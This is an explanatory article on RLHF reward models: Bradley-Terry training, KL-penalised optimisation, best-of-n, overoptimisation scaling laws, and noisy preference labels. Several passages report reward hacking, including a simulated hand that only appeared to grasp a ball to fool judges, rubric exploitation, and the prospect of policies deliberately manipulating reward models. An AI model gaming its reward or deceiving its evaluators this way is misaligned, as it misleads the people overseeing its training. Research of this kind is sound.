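# Reward model quality and training stability in RLHF, and how they limit the aligned model

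## How a reward model is trained and then optimised against

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. People compare pairs of responses, and a second model, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to score any response. The language model then trains to produce responses that score well. Researchers first developed the method for simulated robots and Atari games. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) applied it to summaries of Reddit posts, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) extended it to general instructions. The second paper's project produced OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose three-stage recipe became standard. Labellers preferred responses from its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3,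 which had no such training.

RLHF asks people to compare responses instead of writing example answers for the system to copy, because saying which of two responses is better is often much easier. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of RLHF's statistics, point out that good written answers are expensive and that qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct answer to write down.

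### From comparisons to a score

RLHF starts with a pretrained language model, which has learned only to predict the next piece of text. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, labellers write good responses to a set of prompts and the model trains to imitate them. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model is the reference policy, the version that reinforcement learning starts from. In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is the thing being trained, which here is a language model that assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt.

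The next step is to collect comparisons. For InstructGPT, a team of about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K responses yields K(K−1)/2 pairs, or six pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. Pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily, so when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Keeping all the pairs from a prompt together in one training step prevented this. The labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so the training data itself contained a lot of disagreement.

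The reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a different last layer. The original last layer turns the network's internal state into probabilities for the next token (a word or part of one). Engineers remove it and attach a "scalar head", which outputs one number. The network reads the prompt x and response y and produces a long list of features φ(x, y), 4,096 of them in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The head multiplies each feature by a learned weight and adds up the results:

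r(x, y) = η · φ(x, y)

Training adjusts the weights η and the network beneath them together. What it needs is a rule connecting scores to choices, and nearly everyone takes that rule from the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 treatment of paired comparisons. If a and b are two responses to prompt x, then

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The function σ is the logistic curve, which turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. The Bradley-Terry loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's actual choice, averaged over all pairs:

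loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

Suppose the reward model scores the first response in a pair 1.5 and the second 0.5. The difference is 1, and σ(1) = 0.73, so the model predicts that a labeller will prefer the first response 73% of the time. If the labeller does, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the labeller picks the second response, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31. The correction is larger when the model gave the labeller's choice a lower probability. The gradient on the score difference has magnitude 0.27 in the first case, pushing the scores further apart, and 0.73 in the second, pushing them back together.

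Only the difference between scores for the same prompt affects the reward model's prediction and loss. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 give the same result as 1.5 and 0.5, and a score of 1.5 means nothing on its own. A one-point lead always means odds of about 2.7 to 1 that the higher-scoring response is preferred. Because comparisons can't determine a constant added to every score, Ouyang and colleagues set it by shifting the scores so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged zero.

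The model also assumes that all labellers share one scale of quality and that their disagreements are due to chance. Liu and colleagues note that labellers differ in expertise, attention and values, and that ignoring these differences can bias the scores.

### Training the policy on the score

In the third stage, the policy generates responses to new prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores each response, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Labellers take no part in this stage. The score is called the proxy reward because it stands in for the true objective, or gold reward, which is how good the response really is.

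Training does not simply maximise the proxy reward. The objective is

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the policy, π_ref is the reference policy, and E is the average over prompts and the policy's responses. KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference policy's. It is the average, over responses that the policy writes, of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), and its unit with natural logarithms is the nat. A response that the policy has made ten times as likely as it used to be contributes log 10, or 2.3 nats. The coefficient β sets the price: at β = 0.1, that response pays a penalty of 0.23 points of reward.

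According to Stiennon and colleagues, this penalty is meant to keep the policy from collapsing onto one kind of response and to keep its responses close to those the reward model was trained on.

The objective has an exact solution, which shows how much depends on β:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Return to the pair with scores 1.5 and 0.5. At β = 0.5, the best policy multiplies the odds of the first response over the second by e², about 7.4. At β = 0.1 the factor is e¹⁰, about 22,000. A weak penalty turns a modest lead into near certainty, and it does so equally when the one-point lead is a mistake by the reward model. (Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, rearranges this same formula so that the policy can train on the comparisons directly, with no separate reward model.)

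Nobody can compute the exact solution over all possible texts, so training approximates it. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the dominant algorithm in the early large systems, samples responses from the current policy, scores them, and raises the probability of those that did better than a separate value function predicted. It also limits the ratio of new to old probabilities, so no single update moves the policy far.

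### Best-of-n and its divergence

A reward model can also improve responses with no further training of the policy. In best-of-n sampling, the reference policy writes n responses to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Experimenters like it because it is simple, and because a short formula says how far it moves the distribution:

KL = log n − (n−1)/n

For each response, let u be the fraction of the reference policy's responses that score no higher than it does. For a random response, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under that density, which equals log n plus (n−1) times the average of log u. The average of log u is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n−1)/n.

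The formula gives 2.773 − 0.938 = 1.835 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. Each doubling of n doubles the compute but adds at most 0.7 nats.

Many papers treated the formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling, log n − (n−1)/n, as an equality. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Even if selection produces the good output every time, the divergence is only log 2, or 0.69 nats, whereas the formula gives 1.835 at n = 16 and keeps rising with n. The error comes from drawing the same output more than once. If no response has a probability above δ, the formula overshoots by at most 2n(n−1)δ, which is 480δ at n = 16. The formula is therefore close to exact for paragraphs of free text, where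 δ is tiny, but can be badly wrong for one-word answers.

### Where the score stops tracking quality

Stiennon and colleagues tested the effect of over-optimising a policy against its reward model. They trained summarisation policies against an early version of their reward model, using a range of β values, and asked labellers to compare the results with summaries written by people. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, labellers preferred the policy's summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human judgement.

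Overoptimisation is the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while the gold reward falls. It is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The ceiling is the highest gold reward that a policy reaches when optimised against one fixed reward model, just before the gold reward starts to fall.

Simple noise in the scores cannot produce the fall in gold reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, worked through the case in which the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. If the two have equal variance, half of any apparent gain is real and the other half is noise, but the gold reward still rises whenever the proxy does.

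For response quality to fall while the reward model's score rises, the reward model's errors must grow as the policy changes. This can readily happen because the reward model is trained on one distribution of responses and then has to score another. For InstructGPT, most comparisons came from supervised policies, and only some came from policies already trained with PPO. Once PPO starts, the policy writes responses that were rare or absent in those comparisons. Gao and colleagues illustrate this with length. Suppose the longer response was always better in the labellers' comparisons. The reward model learns that longer is always better, so the policy lengthens its responses, and eventually the extra text stops helping while the score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues had seen very long answers of this kind in other InstructGPT experiments. They expected this distribution shift to be the main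 cause of the fall in quality, though they did not isolate it from other causes.

Optimisation also pushes the policy towards responses that the reward model overrates. The learned score can be written as true quality plus an error. Over the labelled pairs, the errors may be small and may average out. But optimisation favours the highest scores, and a response can score very highly either because it is good or because it has a large error in its favour. Liu and colleagues therefore hold that accuracy on held-out comparisons (the share of pairs that the reward model ranks correctly) cannot by itself guarantee a good policy, because it measures errors on the kinds of responses that were labelled, and optimisation moves the policy away from those.

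### A large reward model in place of the labellers

Studying overoptimisation with human labellers is expensive, because an experimenter has to collect many new judgements at every stage of every training run to detect differences that are often small. Gao and colleagues instead replaced the labellers with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the ground truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, 10% of which they held back for testing. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest, then optimised policies against the proxies using PPO or best-of-n.

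After that, researchers only had to run the gold model to score any policy at any point. This made it practical to run best-of-n with up to 60,000 samples per prompt, a KL divergence of about 10 nats, and to measure how the gold reward rises and then falls. Most later experiments on reward model quality use this design.

The method omits the disagreement that real labellers show, because the gold model always preferred the response it scored higher. The proxy and gold models also shared the GPT-3 architecture, and Gao and colleagues warned that reward models correlate substantially with one another. A mistake common to both models would go undetected, so the method may understate the problem.

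The largest omission from gold-model experiments is the gap between what labellers choose and what people want. In an early robotics experiment, a simulated hand trained on human feedback learned to position itself so that it only appeared to grasp a ball. The labels accurately recorded what the judges thought they saw. Gold-model experiments treat such labels as correct by definition, so they cannot detect this kind of overoptimisation.

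### Learned rewards in 2026

Where a program can check the answer, developers have largely stopped using a learned score. In mathematics the check may be a comparison with a known solution, and in coding a set of tests; the name for this is reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. Fear of the failure just described was part of the motive. The January 2025 report on DeepSeek-R1, as quoted in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), explained that its first-stage model used rule-based rewards because a neural reward model might fall prey to reward hacking in large-scale training. (Reward hacking is the broader term for a policy that earns reward by exploiting flaws in its measure.)

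Verifiers cannot judge whether a reply is helpful, tactful or well written, so developers still use learned rewards for these qualities. Many now use a generative reward model, a language model that judges responses by generating text, often reasoning about them before it gives a score. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites evidence that such models generalise better than Bradley-Terry ones. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes replacing scalar reward models entirely with a generative one guided by rubrics (written lists of criteria), though it still uses a small set of human annotations. *GLM-5* (2026) still uses conventional learned reward models alongside rules and generative models, on the grounds that the conventional ones give steadier scores and train efficiently, even though policies exploit them more easily. The generative judge in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) still learns from preference pairs, with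 a loss close to the one worked through above.

A rubric is still a proxy. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments in which judges who applied the rubric preferred the trained model to the original, while judges without the rubric preferred the original. This happened even when a stronger verifier supplied the training scores.

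## Estimate how much a given reward model can deliver

If the gold reward rises and falls according to a formula, an engineer can measure the early part of the curve and calculate the height of its peak, which is the most the reward model can deliver. Gao and colleagues found two such formulas in their gold-model experiments, one for best-of-n sampling and one for reinforcement learning.

### Two formulas for the gold reward

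They held the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and varied the size of the proxy reward model. They shifted the gold scores so that the starting policy averaged zero and rescaled them to a variance of one, so a gold reward of 1 is one standard deviation above the starting policy's average.

The formulas use d, the square root of the KL divergence. For small changes in a distribution, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so its square root behaves more like an ordinary distance. If R is the gold reward, then

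best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β come from fitting the curve to measurements, and they differ between reward models and between the two methods. For best-of-n, α is the curve's initial slope, before overoptimisation has any effect. For reinforcement learning, α is the gold reward at d = 1, where the logarithm is zero. In both formulas, β determines how quickly the gains from further optimisation shrink.

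These formulas are empirical fits, and the reinforcement learning one cannot be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues tried versions without that defect, but those extrapolated worse. The best-of-n formula has stronger support. The researchers chose it after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the gold reward up to n = 60,000. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward.

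The curves are averages over many prompts, and a single prompt can behave quite differently. One prompt in the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of ten responses, the one that a 12-million-parameter proxy scored highest was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Of 100, it was a sentence about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. By 30,000 samples, it was an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55.

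### Calculating the peak

The peak is where the slope of the curve reaches zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/2β, and putting that distance back into the formula gives a gold reward of α²/4β. (A caption in the paper labels α/2β as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β. It reaches zero when log d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1). At that point α − β log d equals β, so the gold reward is βd.

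The coefficients below are invented to show how the formulas behave.

| Method | α | β | KL divergence at the peak | Gold reward at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 1 | 0.25 | 4 nats (n ≈ 147) | 1.00 |
| Best-of-n | 1 | 0.125 | 16 nats (n ≈ 24 million) | 2.00 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 0.5 | 7.4 nats | 1.36 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 0.4 | 20.1 nats | 1.79 |

Halving β doubles the best-of-n ceiling, but reaching the higher ceiling takes four times the KL divergence. For the better reward model in the table, that would mean sampling 24 million responses per prompt, which is impractical. With 1,000 samples, that model delivers a gold reward of about 1.69, so the sampling budget, rather than overoptimisation, limits the result.

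The KL divergence at the reinforcement learning peak depends exponentially on α/β, so a small error in the fitted coefficients can put the predicted peak far from the real one. Lowering β by a fifth nearly triples the KL divergence at the peak but raises the peak's height by only about a third.

Both curves are fairly flat near the top. At half the peak distance, best-of-n already has 75% of its maximum gold reward and reinforcement learning has 85%. In the first row of the table, about six samples give three-quarters of the gain from 147. Going past the peak loses more reward under best-of-n. At twice the peak distance its whole gain is gone, while reinforcement learning still has 61% of its maximum.

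A KL budget worked out for best-of-n does not carry over to PPO, or the reverse. Gao and colleagues found that PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and to reach overoptimisation. Best-of-n stays close to the reference policy, and its divergence grows with log n. Each PPO step starts from the policy the previous step produced, and without a penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though PPO peaked at a higher gold reward.

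### Estimating the coefficients from a few samples

Dividing the best-of-n formula by d gives a straight line, R/d = α − βd, so measurements at two values of n are enough for a rough estimate of α and β. Suppose a trusted judge finds gains of 0.64 at n = 4 and 0.99 at n = 64. The distances d are 0.80 and 1.78, so the gains per unit of distance are 0.80 and 0.56. The line through those points has α = 1 and β = 0.25, which is the first row of the table. These values give a maximum gain of 1, so the policy is already at 99% of its ceiling at n = 64, and more sampling would be wasted.

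A real estimate needs more values of n and many prompts, because results from a single prompt are noisy, as they were for the riddle. It also needs accurate divergences. Beirami and colleagues showed that the usual formula for the divergence of best-of-n gives only an upper bound, and for very short responses it can place the peak at much too large a divergence.

Not every flawed reward model produces a peak in the true reward. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes four possible shapes for the true reward under best-of-n and similar methods. It may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. In the last case, optimizing against the reward model cannot improve on the reference policy.

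One of their experiments shows that a small flaw in the proxy reward can cause the familiar rise and fall in true reward. They generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and made the proxy reward equal to the true reward except among the highest-scoring responses, where they reversed the relationship. When they reversed only the top 5%, a softer selection rule, tuned using the true reward, beat best-of-n by about 10% from around 50 samples upwards. The chance that a sample includes a response from that 5% rises from about 19% with four responses to 92% with 50. Both responses in a random pair fall within that 5% only once in 400 draws, so a test on random pairs would rarely compare two affected responses.

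### Why noise alone cannot make the gold reward fall

Simple noise in the scores wastes some of the optimisation without making the gold reward fall, and a formula shows why. If X is the gold reward of a response, Z is an independent error and both are normally distributed, the expected gold reward of a response with proxy reward c is

E[X | X + Z = c] = E[X] + (c − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

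The last fraction is the share of the variance in scores that reflects real quality. If the noise has three times the variance of the gold reward and both average zero, the share is a quarter. A response with a proxy reward of 4 then has an expected gold reward of 1, and one with a proxy reward of 8 has an expected gold reward of 2. More noise makes the share smaller but never negative.

The proxy reward in the experiments grew almost in proportion to d. If noise were the only problem, the gold reward would also follow a straight line, with a lower slope. Gao and colleagues therefore read the gap between the proxy reward's slope and α as roughly the effect of noise. They attribute β, which bends the gold reward curve downwards, mostly to distribution shift.

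The argument depends on how the noise is distributed. Gao and colleagues proved the formula for normally distributed noise and, approximately, for noise confined to a small range, but they acknowledge that other kinds might produce a fall. Khalaf and colleagues cite a 2024 demonstration that RLHF can still suffer from reward hacking when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than in a normal distribution.

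### Reward model size, data and policy size

In the gold-model experiments, β fell smoothly for both methods as the reward model grew. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every size, so a larger reward model helped only by lowering β. This let them predict the peak gold reward from a reward model's parameter count.

More comparisons also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation, though the coefficients followed no neat trend. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a Bradley-Terry loss of 0.693. Repeating the same comparisons helped much less than adding new ones. One pass over 2,000 comparisons lowered the average held-out loss to 0.686, and four passes lowered it only to 0.684, with no change in the gold reward. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered the loss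 to 0.655 and gave a substantially better policy. Larger reward models did not need much less data to do clearly better than guessing, but Gao and colleagues note that this contradicts other results inside OpenAI and may be peculiar to their set-up.

Stiennon and colleagues had measured the same two factors with 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons and reward models of 160 million to 13 billion parameters. Doubling the data raised accuracy by about 1.1%, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8%. They also had people judge best-of-n summaries selected with ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with a reference summary. Quality peaked sooner than with the learned reward models, and at a much lower level. So the ceiling depended heavily on the choice of proxy even when people judged the quality.

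Larger policies seem to gain less from a given reward model. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and the larger one started from a higher gold reward and gained less. It did not find the reward model's flaws sooner, as might be expected. Both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. Two sizes are limited evidence, but later work on much larger models also found that larger policies gain less. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained policies of 9 to 200 billion parameters against a fixed 32-billion-parameter reward model and tested them on mathematics, coding and science questions. The average improvement shrank from 4.4% for the smallest policy to 1.9% for the largest.

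Hou and colleagues trained their policies with PPO and GRPO, a variant that compares several responses to the same prompt and needs no value function. The proxy reward rose steadily during training, while results on most reasoning benchmarks improved quickly and then levelled off. A larger reward model helped a little. The 9-billion-parameter policy averaged 50.7 across five benchmarks before PPO, 52.3 after training against a 9-billion-parameter reward model, and 53.5 after training against a 32-billion-parameter one. But the smaller reward model gave better results on AlignBench, a test of general chat quality. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger one may have fitted noise in the human preferences.

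In their experiments, training improved the policy much less than best-of-n with the same reward model did. In the earlier gold-model experiments, however, PPO reached a higher peak than best-of-n. Best-of-n can compare reward models using little compute, but it can overestimate or underestimate what a full training run will achieve.

### How much a set of comparisons can support

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives the missing formula for data, a limit on the gold reward that depends on the number of comparisons and holds however well the reward model uses them.

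Their model is deliberately simple. There is a large pool of possible responses, whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response suits a given prompt with probability p. Labellers compare M pairs, chosen without knowing the rewards or which prompt will come up. A policy then picks a suitable response, and its KL divergence from a policy that knows nothing about the rewards may not exceed K. Its average gain over that uninformed policy is at most

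σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit, and each has its own proof.

The term K reflects the limit on how far the policy can move. An uninformed policy earns the average reward. A standard inequality from information theory limits how much changing the policy can raise that average. For normally distributed rewards, the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. This limit is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). Roughly, K nats allow a policy to concentrate on the best e⁻ᴷ of the responses, which in a normal distribution lie about √(2K) standard deviations above the average. This matches the start of the best-of-n curve, where the gold reward grows in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

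The other term comes from the limited number of responses that labellers have seen. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit a given prompt. The comparisons carry no information about any other response, so choosing one that labellers haven't seen gains nothing on average. Even given the exact gold reward of every response in the comparisons, the policy could do no better than pick the best of about 2pM, and the best of N normal draws is at most about σ√(2 log N) above the average. The 1 in the formula accounts for the option of gaining nothing.

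A policy can come close to this limit. Aouad and colleagues construct a dataset by taking about √(2M) responses and comparing every pair, which uses all M comparisons and gives a complete ranking. The policy then picks the highest-ranked response that suits the prompt, within its KL budget. The gain can fall short of the limit because the ranking covers only about √(2M) responses and log √M is half of log M, but for large budgets it does so by at most a factor of about √2. The same holds when labellers make random mistakes that follow the Bradley-Terry model, provided there are enough comparisons for the mistakes to average out.

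If p = 0.01, with 100,000 comparisons 2pM is 2,000 and the logarithm is 7.6, so the gain cannot exceed about 3.9σ. With 1,000,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 9.9 and the limit is about 4.45σ. Ten times the labelling raises the limit by a little over half a standard deviation, and the next tenfold increase, to 10 million, would raise it by slightly less.

Aouad and colleagues advise increasing the KL budget with log(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, while a larger one risks overoptimisation for no benefit. Each tenfold increase in comparisons justifies about 2.3 more nats. For best-of-n, where the divergence is close to log n − 1, that means sampling ten times as many responses.

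The advice is more useful for adjusting a budget than for setting one, because p, which stands for how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another, is a stylised parameter that an engineer cannot read directly from a real dataset. If p were 0.001 instead of 0.01, the limit for 100,000 comparisons would drop from 3.9σ to about 3.3σ. The formula also levels off where real curves turn down. It gives an upper limit on what any reward model could deliver from the data, but an actual reward model can peak lower and earlier because of its own mistakes.

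### Testing the data formula

Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-model experiment on a larger scale to see whether real reward models follow the predicted growth. The gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A 4-billion-parameter reference policy wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model labelled 300 pairs per prompt. The researchers trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. They then tested the proxies on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached.

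For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, and a line in log M explained 99.0%. Lines in √M and M explained 80.3% and 57.1%, so the experiment clearly rules out those faster kinds of growth, but not growth with log M. When labels contained random errors (about a third differed from the gold model's ranking), log M fitted the smallest proxy very slightly better, at 95.4% against 95.1%. Statistical tests found no difference between the √log M and log M formulas for this proxy, but √log M fitted significantly better for the two larger proxies trained on error-free labels.

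The two formulas are hard to tell apart because log M only doubles between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, from 6.4 to 12.6, and √log M is nearly linear in log M over that range. The choice of formula makes only a moderate difference to a labelling budget. Going from 300,000 to 3 million comparisons would add 30% of the improvement seen between 600 and 300,000 if growth follows √log M, and 37% if it follows log M.

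Every prompt in the experiment had 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The experiment therefore measured growth from adding prompts, and growth from collecting more comparisons on the same prompts may follow a different curve. The theory also assumes that gold scores are normally distributed, but for all four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, the scores had a longer tail of bad responses than of good ones. The fit still held, which suggests that the slow growth does not depend on exact normality.

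Two larger limits are that a gold model again stood in for people and that nobody trained a policy. Aouad and colleagues tested only best-of-n and a reweighting of the reference policy's responses that approximates the exact solution to the RLHF objective. Both methods choose among responses the reference policy has already written. PPO can move the policy towards responses that would almost never appear in such a sample, and the reward model may be much less reliable on those responses.

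### The same rise and fall in other settings

More recent experiments with trained policies do show a peak in the gold score. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a policy trained with rubric rewards on medical questions peaked at a gold score of 31.2% on a separate medical benchmark around step 240. By step 600 the gold score had fallen, while the proxy score had climbed to 72%. A policy trained on science questions lost 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

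The fall also appears when answers are checked against known solutions instead of being scored by a second learned model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the share of correct answers first rose and then fell as the number of samples grew.

The pattern also appears in direct alignment methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which have no separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on summaries of Reddit posts, with seven strengths of KL control, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with ones written by people.

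With all three methods, the policy's win rate rose and then fell as its KL divergence grew. Under weak KL control, most runs peaked within the first quarter of one pass over the data. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the results well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, which has the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The results therefore support a hump-shaped curve in d but don't settle its exact form.

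The 1-billion-parameter model began to deteriorate almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model held up better and, with IPO, showed little or no overoptimisation. This need not contradict the finding that policy size hardly affects overoptimisation, because enlarging the policy in direct alignment also enlarges the reward model. The policy serves as both, since the score of a response is β times the logarithm of how much more likely the policy has made it.

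These methods do not query a separate reward model on unfamiliar text, so Rafailov and colleagues trace their overoptimisation to the comparisons, which only partly determine the policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contain one vote for the first over the second and one vote for the second over the first. The DPO loss is at its minimum whenever the policy treats those two responses alike. A policy can do this by giving each a probability of one half, or by putting all its probability on the third response, which no labeller has seen. Real datasets leave the same freedom because they cover a tiny part of all possible text. In a small simulated version of the problem, all three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences absent from the data.

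### A ceiling for one reward model and one starting policy

The peak of a fitted curve is an upper limit only for the reward model and starting policy used to produce it. A different reward model can change both coefficients. A better starting policy will probably gain less, though its final gold reward may still be higher, because the curve measures improvement over the starting point. The peak also depends on the optimisation method, and differs between PPO and best-of-n. A KL penalty mattered less in the gold-model experiments, where it acted much like early stopping.

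The coefficients should also be remeasured for each new generation of models. Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas might break down once policies could deliberately manipulate a reward model. Their GPT-3 policies were too weak to do this, but today's policies are far more capable.

During a project, teams usually collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model to raise the limit on how good the aligned model can get. In the simulations in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), the improvement began to level off after three rounds.

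## Collect comparisons that cover what the policy will write

Some comparison labels are wrong or contested, which teaches the reward model to overrate poor responses or to separate good responses from poor ones less clearly. Comparisons can also limit the reward model by not covering the kinds of responses that the policy later writes.

### How noisy public datasets are

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the share of doubtful labels in five public datasets.

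| Dataset | Judged by | Samples | Flagged as doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

They used Cleanlab, an open-source tool that trains a classifier on part of the data and predicts the labels of the rest. It rotates the parts until every sample has a prediction from a classifier that wasn't trained on it. Cleanlab flags a sample if the classifier predicts a different label with at least the confidence it usually has for samples with that label.

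The 39% for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness, is probably a share of individual responses, not the share of pairs labelled the wrong way round. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) gives the dataset's size as 161,000 training pairs, half the number of samples in the table, so the estimate seems to label each response separately, as good if it won its comparison and bad if it lost. But many pairs contain two good responses or two bad ones, and a classifier that reads only one of them does not have enough information to determine which won. It may therefore flag a correct label as wrong.

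Estimates based on pairs are mostly lower. A 2024 method described below flags about 25% of HH-RLHF pairs as doubtful, and *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a usual range of 20% to 40% for real preference data. A team can measure its own rate by having experts or a stronger model relabel a random 5% of the pairs, as *Two Minds Better Than One* recommends. For HH-RLHF that is about 8,000 pairs, enough to estimate a rate near 25% to within about one percentage point if the second judge is reliable.

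### Mistakes and real disagreement

Agreement rates cannot distinguish labellers' mistakes from differences in taste. If every pair has a right answer and each labeller independently misses it with probability e, two labellers will disagree on 2e(1 − e) of the pairs. The 73% agreement among InstructGPT's labellers would then imply that e is about 16%. But agreement would also be 73% if nobody made mistakes and about 16% of people sincerely preferred the less popular response in each pair.

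Labelling mistakes and reasonable disagreements need different treatment. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each. In the first, a user asks to reschedule something to 10 AM and one response changes the time to 2 PM. A label that favours this response is a mistake and should be flipped or removed. In the second, one response offers practical help and the other offers empathy, and both are appropriate. If 60% of people prefer the practical one, then under the Bradley-Terry model the scores should differ by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. The other 40% of labels are needed to estimate that difference, and removing them would exaggerate it.

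Asking several people about the same pair helps distinguish occasional mistakes from real disagreement. As more people answer, mistakes are less likely to decide the majority vote, while a real split stays close to 60–40.

### Finding doubtful labels with ten reward models

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) looked for doubtful labels without collecting new labels. They trained ten 7-billion-parameter reward models on the same HH-RLHF comparisons, each in a different random order. For every pair, they subtracted each model's score for the rejected response from its score for the preferred one. They called this difference the preference strength and computed its mean and standard deviation across the ten models.

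The mean was negative for about 25% of the training pairs, even though the models had trained on those labels. One pair, about how to study for a test, had a mean of −5.86, which under the Bradley-Terry model means odds of about 350 to 1 against the labeller's choice. A pair of similar follow-up questions about a running routine had a mean of 0.0027. When a user asked for a singer's home address, a refusal scored 9.16 higher on average than a response that supplied one. The standard deviation across models was larger at both ends of the ranking than in the middle.

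To check the measure, the researchers had GPT-4 relabel the validation pairs. It agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest preference strength, 54.4% of those with strength near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. They also sorted the training data by preference strength, split it into tenths and trained a new reward model on each. Models trained on the lowest two tenths did worse than guessing, and those trained on the next two did about as well as guessing. The highest tenth did not produce the best model, apparently because its pairs were so easy that the model learned superficial patterns.

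Wang and colleagues then tried several corrections:

- Flipping the labels of the lowest-strength pairs turned harmful data into useful data.
- Softening those labels also reduced the damage. Label smoothing replaces the usual loss with −(1 − α) log p − α log(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the labeller's choice and α is a small constant. The model then no longer gains by pushing p all the way to 1.
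- Dropping the doubtful pairs stopped validation accuracy from falling as training continued.

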